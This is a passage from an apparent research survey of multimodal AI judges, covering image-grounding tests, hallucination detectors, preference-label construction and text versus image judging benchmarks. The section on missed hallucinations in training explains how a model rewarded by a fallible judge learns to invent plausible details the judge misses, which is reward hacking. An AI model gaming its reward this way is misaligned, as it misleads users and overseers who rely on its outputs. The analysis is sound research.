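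Each judge took the test under four conditions, one without explanations and three with different kinds of explanation. Blank images lowered discriminability in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and condition. The combinations share judges and questions, so they are not 44 independent results, but they make it unlikely that these judges rely on text alone.

Kumar and colleagues tested the model with each pair's real images, with images shuffled so that each pair had those of a different pair, and with a blank grey square in place of the images. They used the same untrained Qwen3-VL model, observe-first prompt, and image editing and reasoning pairs as in their test of fading attention. They recorded the model's accuracy and its consistency, meaning how often it preferred the same answer after the two answers swapped positions.

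Accuracy fell close to chance with either the shuffled images or the grey square. Consistency was highest with the real images, lower with the grey square and lowest with the shuffled images. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model without an image invents observations that may happen to fit the answers, while a model with the wrong image describes a real scene that contradicts them.

The difference between real and shuffled images is good evidence that image content affected the verdicts, because a model that only checked whether an image was present would have done equally well with both. The fall to chance is less informative because the candidate answers in the editing task are themselves images, so a judge without any images has almost nothing to compare. The prompt also told the model to describe the images, and a judge with an ordinary prompt may rely on them less.

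Blank and swapped images can give opposite impressions of how much a judge relies on the image. In Khanbayov and Kurban's tests, four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was replaced with a blank one and 57% when it was replaced with a different picture. Four general-purpose open models changed fewer verdicts with the blank image (24%) than with the different picture (41%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap, at 90% for blank images and 33% for swapped ones. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that a blank image tests whether a judge reacts to the presence of an image, not whether it uses the content. A judge that rejects everything it can't check would change many verdicts on a blank image.

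### The Verdict Grounding Score

In their own test, Khanbayov and Kurban take a written solution to a question about an image and replace one visual fact in it with a false one. They then edit the image to make the false statement true. For the photograph of four boats tied to a jetty and a fifth adrift, the altered solution might say that five boats are tied up, and the edit would move the drifting boat to the jetty. A judge that bases its verdict on the image should reject the altered solution when given the original image and accept it when given the edited one.

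Let $J(x, r)$ be the judge's verdict on solution $r$ with image $x$, let $\tilde{x}$ be the edited image and let $x^{+}$ be a harmless re-encoding of the original, which looks the same but has slightly different pixels. The Verdict Grounding Score is

$$\text{VGS} = \Pr[J(\tilde{x}, r) \ne J(x, r)] - \Pr[J(x^{+}, r) \ne J(x, r)].$$

The second term removes changes due to instability. A judge that ignores the image scores 0. A judge that is always right scores 1, and so does one that is always wrong, because the score measures whether the judge uses the image, not whether it is correct.

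Khanbayov and Kurban's second measure needs no edited image. The judge scores the correct solution and the altered one with the original picture, and the detection rate is the share of cases in which the correct solution gets the higher score. If the two solutions are equally plausible as text, a judge that can't see the image will prefer each of them equally often, so its detection rate can't exceed 50%. Ties lower the rate further, to an expected 30% if 40% of cases are ties.

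### How a judge that looks can score low

A verdict can follow an edit only if the edit changes the value the judge uses. Suppose a judge counts the boats correctly in 90 of 100 original photographs but in only 40 of the edited versions, where the added boat is often half hidden behind the others. Re-encoding changes 5 of its verdicts. The judge's detection rate is 0.90, but its VGS is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. If it had counted correctly in only 10 of the edited versions, its VGS would have been 0.05, almost the same as a blind judge's, even though it counted the boats in the originals just as well.

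Let $\pi_1$ be the share of original images that the judge reads correctly and $\pi_2$ the share of edited images. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that, under certain assumptions, the detection rate equals $\pi_1$ and the rate of verdict changes under the edit equals $\pi_2$. It follows that

$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = (\text{detection rate} - \text{VGS}) - \Pr[J(x^{+}, r) \ne J(x, r)].$$

In the example, 0.90 − 0.35 − 0.05 gives 0.50, the drop from 90 readable originals to 40 readable edits.

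The proof assumes that the image affects the verdict only through one visual fact, which either matches the solution's claim or does not, and that any randomness in the judge is the same for every version of the image. It also assumes that the correct and altered solutions are equally plausible as text, that the judge scores them by the same rule, and that the judge never misreads the original image as showing the false value. This last assumption fails for yes-or-no facts, because any misreading gives the false value. If all the assumptions hold and the edit makes the fact no easier to read, VGS can't exceed the detection rate, so it may understate how well a judge reads ordinary images but never overstate it.

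A judge's "reading" here means the value it acts on. If a judge perceives the fifth boat but a language prior overrides that perception, then under the proof's definition it has failed to read the edit. An auditor might well call this a grounding failure, so a low VGS with a high detection rate does not completely rule out grounding failures.

### The audit of nine judges

Khanbayov and Kurban applied both measures to nine judges on four datasets. The main datasets were ChartQA, with 100 items about charts, and HallusionBench, with 104 items designed to provoke visual mistakes. People checked 50 edits from each and found all 100 valid. The other two datasets came from MathVista (16 items) and ScienceQA (22 items).

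The table shows the ChartQA results for six of the judges. The last two columns give the share of verdicts that changed.

| Judge | VGS | Detection rate | Blank image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
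| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to a blank chart than the other models did, but it rarely followed an edit or detected a false value. An auditor who used only blank images would have ranked it first.

Gemini-3.5-Flash had the highest mean VGS across the four datasets (0.70), followed by VisualPRM-8B, a trained process reward model (0.57). The detection rate was at least as high as VGS in 35 of the 36 combinations. The exception was on MathVista, which had only 16 items, so one verdict shifts a rate by six points.

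On the two main datasets, the median judge acted on 54% of the edits whose original detail it could read ($\pi_2 / \pi_1$). The proof does not cover half of the results behind this figure, because HallusionBench has yes-or-no facts. On ChartQA alone, the median from the published numbers is about 60%, ranging from 6% for Llama-3.2-Vision to roughly 100% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether judges miss edits because the edits are too small. They changed the bars in the charts by different amounts, expecting larger changes to be easier to notice. For three of the four judges, larger edits did not change more verdicts, so the cause of the missed edits is still unknown.

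### How solid the false alarms are

If an auditor concluded that any judge with a VGS below 0.20 does not use the image, a detection rate above 50% would contradict that conclusion in six of the 36 combinations. Khanbayov and Kurban regard these six as certified false alarms.

Four of the six cases are weak. Three have detection rates between 0.51 and 0.58 on about 100 items each, where guessing has a standard error of 5 points, and the fourth is 9 out of 16. When Khanbayov and Kurban ran the five open judges without images, some detection rates reached 0.60 on HallusionBench and 0.64 on ScienceQA, so a blind judge can exceed 50%. The fifth case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench, has a convincing detection rate of 0.71, but its VGS of 0.19 is just under the cut-off and clearly above zero, so the VGS already indicates some use of the image.

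The clearest case is Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA questions that ask for the capital of the state highlighted on a map. The judge scored the correct solution above the altered one on all 22 items, a detection rate of 1.00, yet its VGS was 0.00 because of how scores were converted into verdicts. Editing the map lowered the judge's mean score from 8.2 to 6.5 out of 10, but individual scores rarely crossed the threshold for acceptance.

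A developer who uses the judge only to accept or reject answers gets the same verdict whatever the map shows, so the test's score of zero is accurate for that use. It is a false alarm for a developer who ranks answers by the judge's scores, because the ranking benefits from the judge's reading of the map.

The case also fits the theory poorly. The judge's detection rate should equal its share of correct readings when asked directly about the maps, but Khanbayov and Kurban found that the two differed by 0.86. They attribute the mismatch to the cut-off, although neither quantity depends on it. On MathVista, three of four judges broke another assumption. They gave correct solutions that ended in "yes" about 7 to 9 points, but gave correct solutions that ended in "no" only 3 to 5.

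The audit has other limits. The errors are synthetic, two of the datasets are tiny, and each test was run only once. Eight of the nine judges are at least a generation old, and none used an extended reasoning mode. Khanbayov and Kurban worked out the theory after seeing that VGS was usually below the detection rate. They predicted the same result for a new judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, before testing it, and the prediction held on all four datasets. Neither VGS nor the detection rate reliably predicted how often a judge would pick a wrong answer from several candidates.

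### Matched pairs from a simulator

A simulator can change the correct verdict without any image editing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used simple grid worlds in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, where an agent has to open doors, avoid hazards or find objects. The judge sees pictures of the agent's route and decides whether the agent completed the task. Each successful route has a counterpart in which a small change to the world makes the same actions fail. A judge passes a pair only if it accepts the success and rejects the failure, so random guessing would pass 25% of pairs.

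On 432 pairs, GPT-5.4 passed 32.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 8.8%. A judge can score below guessing by rejecting nearly everything, and in a smaller run Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 91.7% of the failures but accepted only 25.0% of the successes. In another task, GPT-5.4 accepted only about 6% of the successful routes, so it was unreliable even though it gave the same verdicts whether the pictures arrived separately or combined into one.

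Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 the simulator's own record of each state instead of the pictures. Its pass rate on 98 pairs rose from 46.9% to 76.5%. This suggests that more than half of its failures came from difficulty extracting information from the pictures, while the rest persisted even with perfect information.

### Whether judges are "nearly blind" to images

Zou and colleagues based this claim on low image reliance scores, which count only the net effect of removing the image. If removing the image turns 11 correct verdicts into wrong ones and 9 wrong verdicts into correct ones, the judge loses two correct verdicts although 20 have changed. In general,

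$$|\text{accuracy with image} - \text{accuracy without}| \le \text{share of verdicts that change}.$$

GPT-4o's image reliance score on MLLM-as-a-Judge is about 1 point, which means that removing the image changed at least 1% of its verdicts. But given its accuracies with and without the image, as many as 68% could have changed. A small score is therefore not enough to conclude that a judge ignores the image.

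The edits give more direct evidence. GPT-4o's VGS on ChartQA was 0.27 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.38), while a judge that didn't use the image would score 0. Across the audit, VGS differed from zero in 23 of the 36 combinations after correction for multiple tests. These judges scored single solutions with planted errors instead of comparing two answers, so the figures don't apply to Zou and colleagues' benchmarks. But they do rule out that such models generally ignore the image when they judge.

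Zou and colleagues' results support the narrower claim that the image adds little to accuracy on the two benchmarks they used. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge checks answers against the image.

To find out whether a judge will catch false statements about ordinary pictures, a developer should measure its detection rate on unedited images, and repeat the test without images to see how many it can catch from the text alone. VGS is the better test of whether the final accept-or-reject verdict follows the facts, but a developer should take a second measurement before discarding a judge with a low VGS.

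## Hallucination detection as a part of judging

In many preference pairs, including most in VL-RewardBench, the better answer has fewer hallucinations, which are statements about the image that the image does not support. A judge can compare such answers by checking each claim, and research on hallucination detectors shows how accurate this can be.

### What counts as a hallucination

In research on text generation, "hallucination" meant fluent output that was unfaithful to its input. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) describes how the term came to cover images as "object hallucination", the prediction of absent or incorrect objects. Researchers later added wrong attributes, relations and events, and then miscounts and misread text, as Vázquez, Li and colleagues recount in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*. Their competition for hallucination detectors uses five types: invention, mischaracterisation,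 misread text, miscounting and other.

A formal definition comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniHallu*. If $C(y)$ is the set of claims in answer $y$ and $G(x)$ is everything that follows from image $x$, the answer is hallucinated if

$$\exists\, c \in C(y) : c \notin G(x).$$

A response contains a hallucination if even one of its claims is unsupported. Other faults need different checks, as shown by these statements about the photograph of four rowing boats tied to a jetty and a fifth adrift.

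| Statement | Kind | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "Five boats are tied to the jetty." | Hallucination | The photograph |
| "Four boats with two ropes each make nine ropes." | Reasoning mistake | Arithmetic |
| "Nobody built rowing boats before 1950." | False statement about the world | General knowledge |
| "The fifth boat could float away." | Justified inference | The photograph and everyday knowledge |

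Some research uses "hallucination" more broadly. HallusionBench, for instance, covers both errors that depend on the image and errors from stored knowledge, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025).

Claims that the image neither confirms nor rules out are harder to classify. Suppose an answer says there are oars in the boats, which is likely, but the sides of the boats would hide them. The verification prompt in *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) accepts only clearly visible objects, so it would reject the oars. The judging prompt in *SAVAA* (2026) counts an object as hallucinated only if the image gives strong evidence that it isn't there, so the oars would pass.

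An unreadable sign raises the same problem. If an answer claims that a blurred sign reads "No swimming", the diagnostic prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) would class the claim as ambiguous and therefore not a hallucination.

By the definition used here, both claims are hallucinations if the answer presents them as facts, even if they happen to be true, because the image does not support them. An inference is justified when the image leaves no reasonable alternative. We can infer that an untied boat on open water can float away, but not what happened to its oars, since someone may have carried them ashore. The choice of rule also affects a judge's measured accuracy, because a judge trained under the lenient rule will seem to make mistakes on a benchmark labelled under the strict one.

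An answer can also name an object without claiming that the picture shows it. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, give the example of "a bench for people to sit on", which does not imply that any people are visible. They call such mentions non-assertive, a category in which they also include denials ("no cars are visible"), guesses marked as guesses, and objects that appear only in a painting or logo.

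### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

To confirm that a picture contains a dog, a judge needs to find one dog. To establish that there is none, it has to rule out every place where a dog could be. If $m(r) = 1$ means that region $r$ matches the object, the two conditions are

$$\text{present: } \exists\, r : m(r) = 1, \qquad \text{absent: } \forall\, r : m(r) = 0.$$

Each extra region a model examines is another chance for a false match. If a model examines 256 regions and has an independent 0.1% chance of mistaking something else for a dog in each, the chance of at least one false match is $1 - 0.999^{256}$, or about 23%. In a real model, errors in neighbouring regions are related, so the risk probably grows more slowly. The model processes all regions in parallel, so a larger search mainly increases the risk of error rather than the time taken.

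A claim that gives a location is easier to refute. In the park name example, the wrong answer placed the name on a bench, so the judge only had to look at the bench to reject it. To confirm the correct answer, that no name was visible, the judge would have had to search the whole picture.

Failing to detect an object does not prove that it is absent. The object detectors in Yang and colleagues' *OmniHallu* system often missed small objects, so a checker that treats undetected objects as absent will flag true claims about them as hallucinations.

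Absent objects are even harder for a model to reject when it expects to see them. In *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a caption of a computer screen mentioned the Safari browser icon, which normally appears in the row of icons on a Mac. The icon was missing from this screen, but most of the tested models failed to flag the claim. A captioning model's confidence does not solve the problem because it reflects how plausible the next token is rather than how well the image supports it, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*.

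### From CHAIR and POPE to claim checking

CHAIR, a measure that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the objects named in a caption with a list of the objects in the image. Its per-object version is

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}.$$

A caption that names a dog, a chair, a cup and a book scores 0.25 if only the cup is absent from the image. The score covers only objects in the annotators' categories, and it ignores wrong colours and positions. It also counts every mention of an object as a claim that the object is present.

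Hsu and colleagues measured the effect of that last simplification on captions from five VLMs. CHAIR counted 46% to 54% of non-assertive mentions, which don't assert that an object is present, as hallucinations. This barely affected the score of LLaVA-1.5, an older model that hallucinated in 28.2% of its assertive mentions. The effect was larger for the four newer models. They hallucinated in only 5.7% to 8.9% of their assertive mentions, so non-assertive mentions made up 28% to 37% of the objects that CHAIR counted as hallucinated.

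POPE, a 2023 benchmark, asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a dog in the image. The replies are easy to score, but they don't show what a model would hallucinate in a long description.

Most current detectors that check whole answers split the answer into claims, check each claim and combine the results. In *OmniHallu*, GPT-4.1 splits the answer. From "Five wooden rowing boats are tied to the jetty", it might extract that there is a jetty, that the boats are rowing boats, that they are wooden and that five are tied up. On a sample of image tasks, the claims it extracted covered 96% of those that people had listed.

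An object detector then checks claims about objects, and three VLMs vote on claims about attributes, relations and events. Finally, GPT-5.2 labels each claim using the votes and the evidence. Without the splitting step, the system's macro F1 on image descriptions fell from 83.0 to 75.0. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for false and true claims and gives both classes equal weight.

To compare two answers, a judge also has to turn the claim labels into a score for each answer. It can count the flagged claims, calculate their share of all claims, or weight them by severity. With a plain count, a wrong shade of blue affects the score as much as an invented person. The detector in *Beyond Seeing* (2026) weights errors by severity and gives a major error 3 points.

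### A worked example

Suppose the chosen answer contains ten true claims, while the rejected answer contains nine true claims and one false one. A checker judges each claim independently, flagging 5% of true claims and 70% of false ones. The answer with fewer flags wins, and a coin toss decides ties.

The rejected answer gets no flags only if the checker misses the false claim and flags none of the nine true claims. The probability of this is $0.3 \times 0.95^9$, or 18.9%. The other probabilities are calculated the same way.

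| Number of flags | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 18.9% |
| 1 | 31.5% | 53.1% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 22.8% |
| 3 or more | 1.2% | 5.2% |

Combining the two columns shows that the chosen answer has fewer flags in 57.8% of cases, the same number in 29.8% and more in 12.4%. If half of the ties count as correct, the judge's accuracy is 57.8 + 14.9, or 72.7%.

The judge is right 83.1% of the time when the checker catches the false claim and 48.3% of the time when the checker misses it. The second figure is slightly below chance because the chosen answer has one more true claim that the checker could wrongly flag.

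For two answers with $n$ claims each, one of them false, let $c$ be the share of false claims caught and $f$ the share of true claims wrongly flagged. If $D$ is the difference in wrong flags between the two sets of $n-1$ true claims, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c - f}{2}\,\big[P(D = 0) + P(D = 1)\big].$$

As the answers grow longer, wrong flags accumulate, the two sets differ more often, and the term in brackets shrinks. The false claim still adds at most one flag. The table shows the effect of length under two scoring rules.

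| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Fewest flags wins | Smallest share of flags wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 true | 4 true, 1 false | 77% | 77% |
| 10 true | 9 true, 1 false | 73% | 73% |
| 20 true | 19 true, 1 false | 68% | 68% |
| 40 true | 39 true, 1 false | 63% | 63% |
| 30 true | 9 true, 1 false | 43% | 76% |
| 10 true | 29 true, 1 false | 87% | 66% |

Counting flagged claims puts long answers at a disadvantage. An answer with 30 true claims loses more often than it wins against a short answer that contains a falsehood. Using the share of flagged claims corrects this, but it makes a false claim count less in a long answer.

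Accuracy is higher if the two answers share their true claims and the checker treats each shared claim the same way in both. Wrong flags then cancel out, so $D$ is always 0 and accuracy is 82.5% at any length. Checking only the claims on which the answers differ therefore helps.

The example also shows why individual flags are unreliable. The two answers contain 19 true claims and one false one, so the checker raises on average 0.95 wrong flags and 0.7 correct ones. Only 42% of its flags are right, despite the low false-flag rate. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited a checker of text answers and found that only 44.7% to 50.6% of the claims it flagged were true hallucinations. Some of the other flags came from differences between sources or guideline versions, not from mistakes by the checker.

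### Error rates of recent detectors

The table shows how four detectors performed on image descriptions in Yang and colleagues' tests. In a self-check, a single model reasons about each claim without other tools. UNIHD is an earlier system that splits and checks claims. The last column applies the formula above to two answers with ten claims each.

| Detector | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Implied judge accuracy |
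|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, self-check | 64.1% | 18.7% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, self-check | 73.9% | 19.5% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 with UNIHD | 77.5% | 20.1% | 62% |
| *OmniHallu* with GPT-5.2 | 81.3% | 17.3% | 65% |

All four have much higher false-flag rates than the 5% in the example. *OmniHallu* catches more false claims than the checker in the example, but the implied judge accuracy is about eight points lower because false flags obscure the real difference between the answers. Descriptions in this test averaged only 4.2 claims, and for four claims the same rates imply an accuracy of about 72%.

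*OmniHallu*'s lead also comes largely from its newer reasoning model. With GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5.2, its macro F1 was 78.4, slightly below the 78.9 of UNIHD with GPT-4.1. The precision and recall figures also imply different shares of false claims in the test set, so the error rates are approximate. They may also be too low, because the team dropped the 24.3% of samples on which its three annotators disagreed.

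Another type of detector uses the captioning model's internal signals, such as its attention to the image. Hsu and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the objects that were in the image. Four trained detectors of this type caught between 43% and 77% of the hallucinated objects, depending on the detector and the captioning model. In the ten-claim example, a judge with these rates would have an accuracy of 59% to 69%. Developers who only have access to a model's text can't use such detectors.

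A fifth trained detector, which never saw the image, still caught 35% to 68% of the hallucinated objects, partly because hallucinations tend to come late in long captions. Position alone distinguished them from true mentions fairly well. A detector that relies on position or wording can therefore score well in such a test without checking the image. As a judge, it could penalise an accurate answer just for being long.

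All the detectors also flagged non-assertive mentions, at rates between 14% and 80%. One of them, SVAR, flagged 97% to 100% of denials. This is a serious fault in a judge, because the correct answer to a question about something absent is often a denial, such as saying that no park name was visible.

Finding exactly which words are wrong is harder. Vázquez and colleagues had 27 teams mark hallucinated passages in answers in four languages. They measured overlap by dividing the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked by the number that either marked. The best result, averaged over the languages, was 0.51. Two 20-character passages that share 13 or 14 characters have about that overlap.

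Systems found no hallucination in 30.7% to 46.0% of the answers, depending on the language, while annotators found none in only 15.5% to 25.5%. The competition also had no clear winner. The leading team in English could have placed anywhere from first to tenth with a different sample of test questions.

Results are lower still on long captions. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro describe 1,000 images in captions that averaged more than 200 words, and people corrected the mistakes. VLMs then had to mark the wrong words. Qwen3.5-397B had the best F1, 0.13, and found 16% of the wrong words. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.12 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.07.

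A judge can choose the right answer if it knows that a sentence is wrong, even if it can't mark the exact words, so these scores understate how well the models could judge. But if a model finds almost none of the wrong words in a long description, its written reasons for a verdict are probably unreliable.

### Models that deny their own hallucinations

A model may be able to recognise its own hallucinations if asked the right question. Kumar and colleagues credit Han and colleagues (2025) with finding that models, when asked directly, deny that the objects they invented exist.

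Kumar and colleagues do not give a rate, and denials alone would be weak evidence, because a model that answered "no" to every question would also deny every object it had invented. A proper test would also ask about objects that are in the picture and count how many the model wrongly denies.

*DetailVerifyBench* suggests that such recognition depends on the task. When Gemini 3 Pro reviewed its own captions, it found only 10% of the wrong words. A direct question about a dog names the object to look for, but in a 200-word caption the model has to decide which of dozens of claims to check. If this explains the difference, a judge should do better when it turns each claim into a separate question. That would fit the large gain from splitting answers in *OmniHallu*.

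### How hallucination preference labels are made

A judge learns what counts as a hallucination from labelled pairs, and each method of making these pairs introduces its own errors. Three of the datasets that VL-RewardBench draws on illustrate the main methods.

Because POVID plants the errors in its rejected answers, its labels are cheap and usually right, but the errors may differ from those models make on their own. Wang and colleagues added artificial errors to their corrected captions, and the best F1 for detecting them was 0.66, compared with 0.13 for real errors. Some of the gap may reflect how many errors the captions contained, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a judge trained or tested on planted errors will look better than it is.

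Judges can also detect planted errors from the text alone. When Wang and colleagues used two rounds of filtering to remove the errors that GPT-5.2 could find without the image, the F1 of Qwen3-VL-8B with the image fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Part of its earlier success probably came from detecting implausible wording. Wang and colleagues also found that models ranked in much the same order on planted and real errors, so planted errors are more useful for comparing judges than for estimating their accuracy.

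In RLAIF-V, a model checks each answer claim by claim, and the results determine the preference. This works on real answers at scale, but the checker's mistakes carry over into the labels. With the error rates of the worked example, about 27% of the labels would be wrong. Dropping the tied pairs would reduce this to 18% but discard 30% of the data.

A judge trained on a hallucination checker's labels can learn to repeat the checker's mistakes. If the test labels come from the same checker, those mistakes count as correct answers. Using several checkers helps only if their errors differ, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake they all make.

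In RLHF-V, people correct the false parts of a model's answer, and the corrected version becomes the preferred one. The errors are ones the model actually made, and the label is right as long as the correction improves the answer. But if annotators overlook a false claim, it stays in both answers, and the pair gives a judge no signal to penalise it. The two answers also share most of their text, so when a judge wrongly flags a shared passage, the mistake counts against both answers and cancels out. This doesn't happen with two independently written answers, so a judge that learns from such pairs to spot one altered passage may do worse on them.

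*Beyond Seeing* automates this kind of correction. A detector lists the errors in an answer, and a model rewrites the answer to remove them. An error the detector misses can remain in both versions, as with human correction. The detector can also flag a true statement by mistake, which can lead the model to delete it and produce a "preferred" answer that is worse than the original.

The human check that Li and colleagues added for VL-RewardBench should have removed many wrong labels, but training sets are usually too large for people to check. Kumar and colleagues, for example, trained their judge on data that included 20,000 pairs from RLAIF-V.

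### How missed hallucinations enter training

When a judge supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, a hallucination that it misses can earn more than a plain answer. Suppose a judge adds 1 point for each detail in an answer and deducts 2 points for each detail that it flags. An invented detail then earns, on average,

$$1 - 2c$$

points, where $c$ is the probability that the judge catches it. At a catch rate of 70%, inventing a detail costs 0.4 points. At 40%, it earns 0.2 points, so training makes the model more likely to invent.

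A judge's average catch rate can hide large differences between types of hallucination. A judge might catch 90% of wrong colours but only 20% of invented objects that fit the scene, such as oars in a boat that has none. If an error gains one point when missed and loses one when caught, a wrong colour loses 0.8 points on average and an invented oar gains 0.6. Training then shifts the model from wrong colours to invented objects, and the judge's overall catch rate falls even though the judge hasn't changed. A catch rate measured before training can therefore overstate how well the judge will work later.

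In 2023, Sun and colleagues proposed an early remedy called factually augmented RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They gave the reward model additional facts, such as image captions and the correct options for multiple-choice questions. These facts were meant to limit reward hacking, where a model earns high rewards by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

The extra text helps only with details that it covers. A caption that mentions four tied boats shows that an answer counting five is wrong, but it doesn't help check what the answer says about a sign on the jetty. *ClaimDiff-RL* goes further with a prompt for comparing a new caption with a reference caption and then checking each difference against the image. However, a claim doesn't count as a hallucination under this prompt if the image can't settle it. If a developer penalized only the hallucinations counted this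 way and also rewarded detail, a model could earn points by guessing what unreadable signs say.

False flags also distort training. Hsu and colleagues warn that a method could improve its hallucination scores by making a model hedge or deny less often, without reducing real hallucinations. A reward based on a detector that penalises "possibly a remote control" or "no cars are visible" would likewise train the model to omit such guesses and denials, even when they were the most accurate things it could say about the picture.

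## Whether judging multimodal outputs is harder than judging text

Extending text judges to images and speech "remains challenging", according to *Flex-Judge* (2025). The argument that judging is harder when an image is involved rests on four claims:

1. A verdict on an answer about an image requires everything that a verdict on text requires, plus a comparison of the answer's claims with the image.
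2. Models compare text with an image less reliably than they compare text with text.
3. The judge and the model that wrote the answers often share image encoders and training data, so they make the same visual mistakes.
4. Fluency and detail predict human preferences well enough that a judge can score well without looking at the image.

Text judges have some of the same problems, though, and they also do badly on difficult pairs.

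### Scores on text benchmarks

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a set of 350 difficult answer pairs, from questions with checkable answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and paired a correct answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, style gives a judge little help.

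GPT-4o judged 50.9% of these pairs correctly with a simple prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that told it to write its own answer first. With the second prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 80.9%.

Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as barely better than random guessing, but that depends on the kind of guessing. They ran each judge on both orders of a pair and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong, so a judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25%. A judge with a stable but arbitrary preference for one of the answers would score 50%. GPT-4o was therefore more consistent than a coin toss, though perhaps no better at picking the correct answer.

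Newer judges do much better. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.8% for Qwen3.5-27B with an ordinary judging prompt. The paper's system, which lets a judge consult rubrics and run checks as needed, reached 85.2% with a larger Qwen model. A rival system, OpenRS, reached 93.1% with an evaluation set-up customised for the benchmark.

The best-known text benchmarks for reward models are *RewardBench* (2024) and its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The original pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. *RewardBench 2* gives the model four answers to each prompt, usually with only one correct, so guessing yields 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and "ties". The ties questions have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow, and their scoring also depends on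 how far the model rates the correct answers above the wrong ones. The final score is the unweighted mean of the six areas.

The best model in that paper was Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, which scored 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%. In 2026, Skill-RM reached 85.0%, or 86.0% with extra resources for each question.

The format strongly affects such scores. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a scalar text model, scored 95.0% on the original benchmark, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), but 76.5% on RewardBench 2. If a model prefers the correct answer to any one wrong answer with probability $p$, and the three comparisons are independent, it picks the correct answer out of four with probability

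$$p^3.$$

A score of 76.5% then corresponds to $p \approx 91.5\%$. All three comparisons use the correct answer's score, so mistakes tend to occur together and the real $p$ is probably somewhat lower. Even so, a large part of the 18.5-point drop probably comes from having four answers instead of two.

The table shows GPT-4o's scores on three text benchmarks, as listed in *Skill-RM*, and on three multimodal ones. RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect small differences in content despite differences in style. The last column shows how much of the distance from guessing to a perfect score GPT-4o covered.

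| Benchmark | Material | GPT-4o (%) | Guessing (%) | Distance covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Text | 64.9 | 25 | 53 |
| RM-Bench | Text | 73.1 | 50 | 46 |
| JudgeBench | Text | 59.8 | 25 or 50 | 46 or 20 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Images and text | 71.3 | 50 | 43 |
| VL-RewardBench | Images and text | 62.4 | 50 | 25 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Images and text | 59.7 | 50 | 19 |

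The raw scores for text and multimodal material overlap almost completely. After correction for guessing, the text scores are mostly higher, but this doesn't show that text is easier to judge, because the benchmarks use different criteria for selecting pairs. For VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues kept pairs that small VLMs had misjudged, while JudgeBench uses pairs that are difficult for GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored more than 30 points higher on VL-RewardBench's random control pairs than on the filtered ones, so selection can change a score by more than any difference between text and images in the table.

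### Text judges also need evidence

A multimodal judge has to check claims against an image, but many text judges also have a source to check against, such as the document an answer summarises. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied the information given to text judges on seven benchmarks. That information mattered more than which of three judges was used, even though the judges' prices differed 10- to 17-fold.

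In another experiment, a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the material the answers had to respect. The system finished worse than it started on both instruction following and question answering. Its instruction following declined further with each round, even when the judge could see the user's request but not the constraints. A text judge that can't see the source material thus resembles a multimodal judge that ignores the image.

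Adding evidence to the prompt doesn't guarantee that a text judge will use it well. When *Skill-RM* added general and question-specific evaluation resources directly to Qwen3.5-27B's prompt, the model's score rose from 80.8% to 86.6% on JudgeBench but fell from 89.8% to 74.9% on RM-Bench.

The fair comparison is therefore between a judge with an image and a text judge with a written source. Both have to understand the question, find the claims that matter and weigh the mistakes. Some of this skill carries over from text to images. *Flex-Judge* found that a judge trained only on text reasoning could also evaluate answers about images. But when Park and colleagues gave such a judge answers with planted visual errors, nearly a quarter of its verdicts were wrong.

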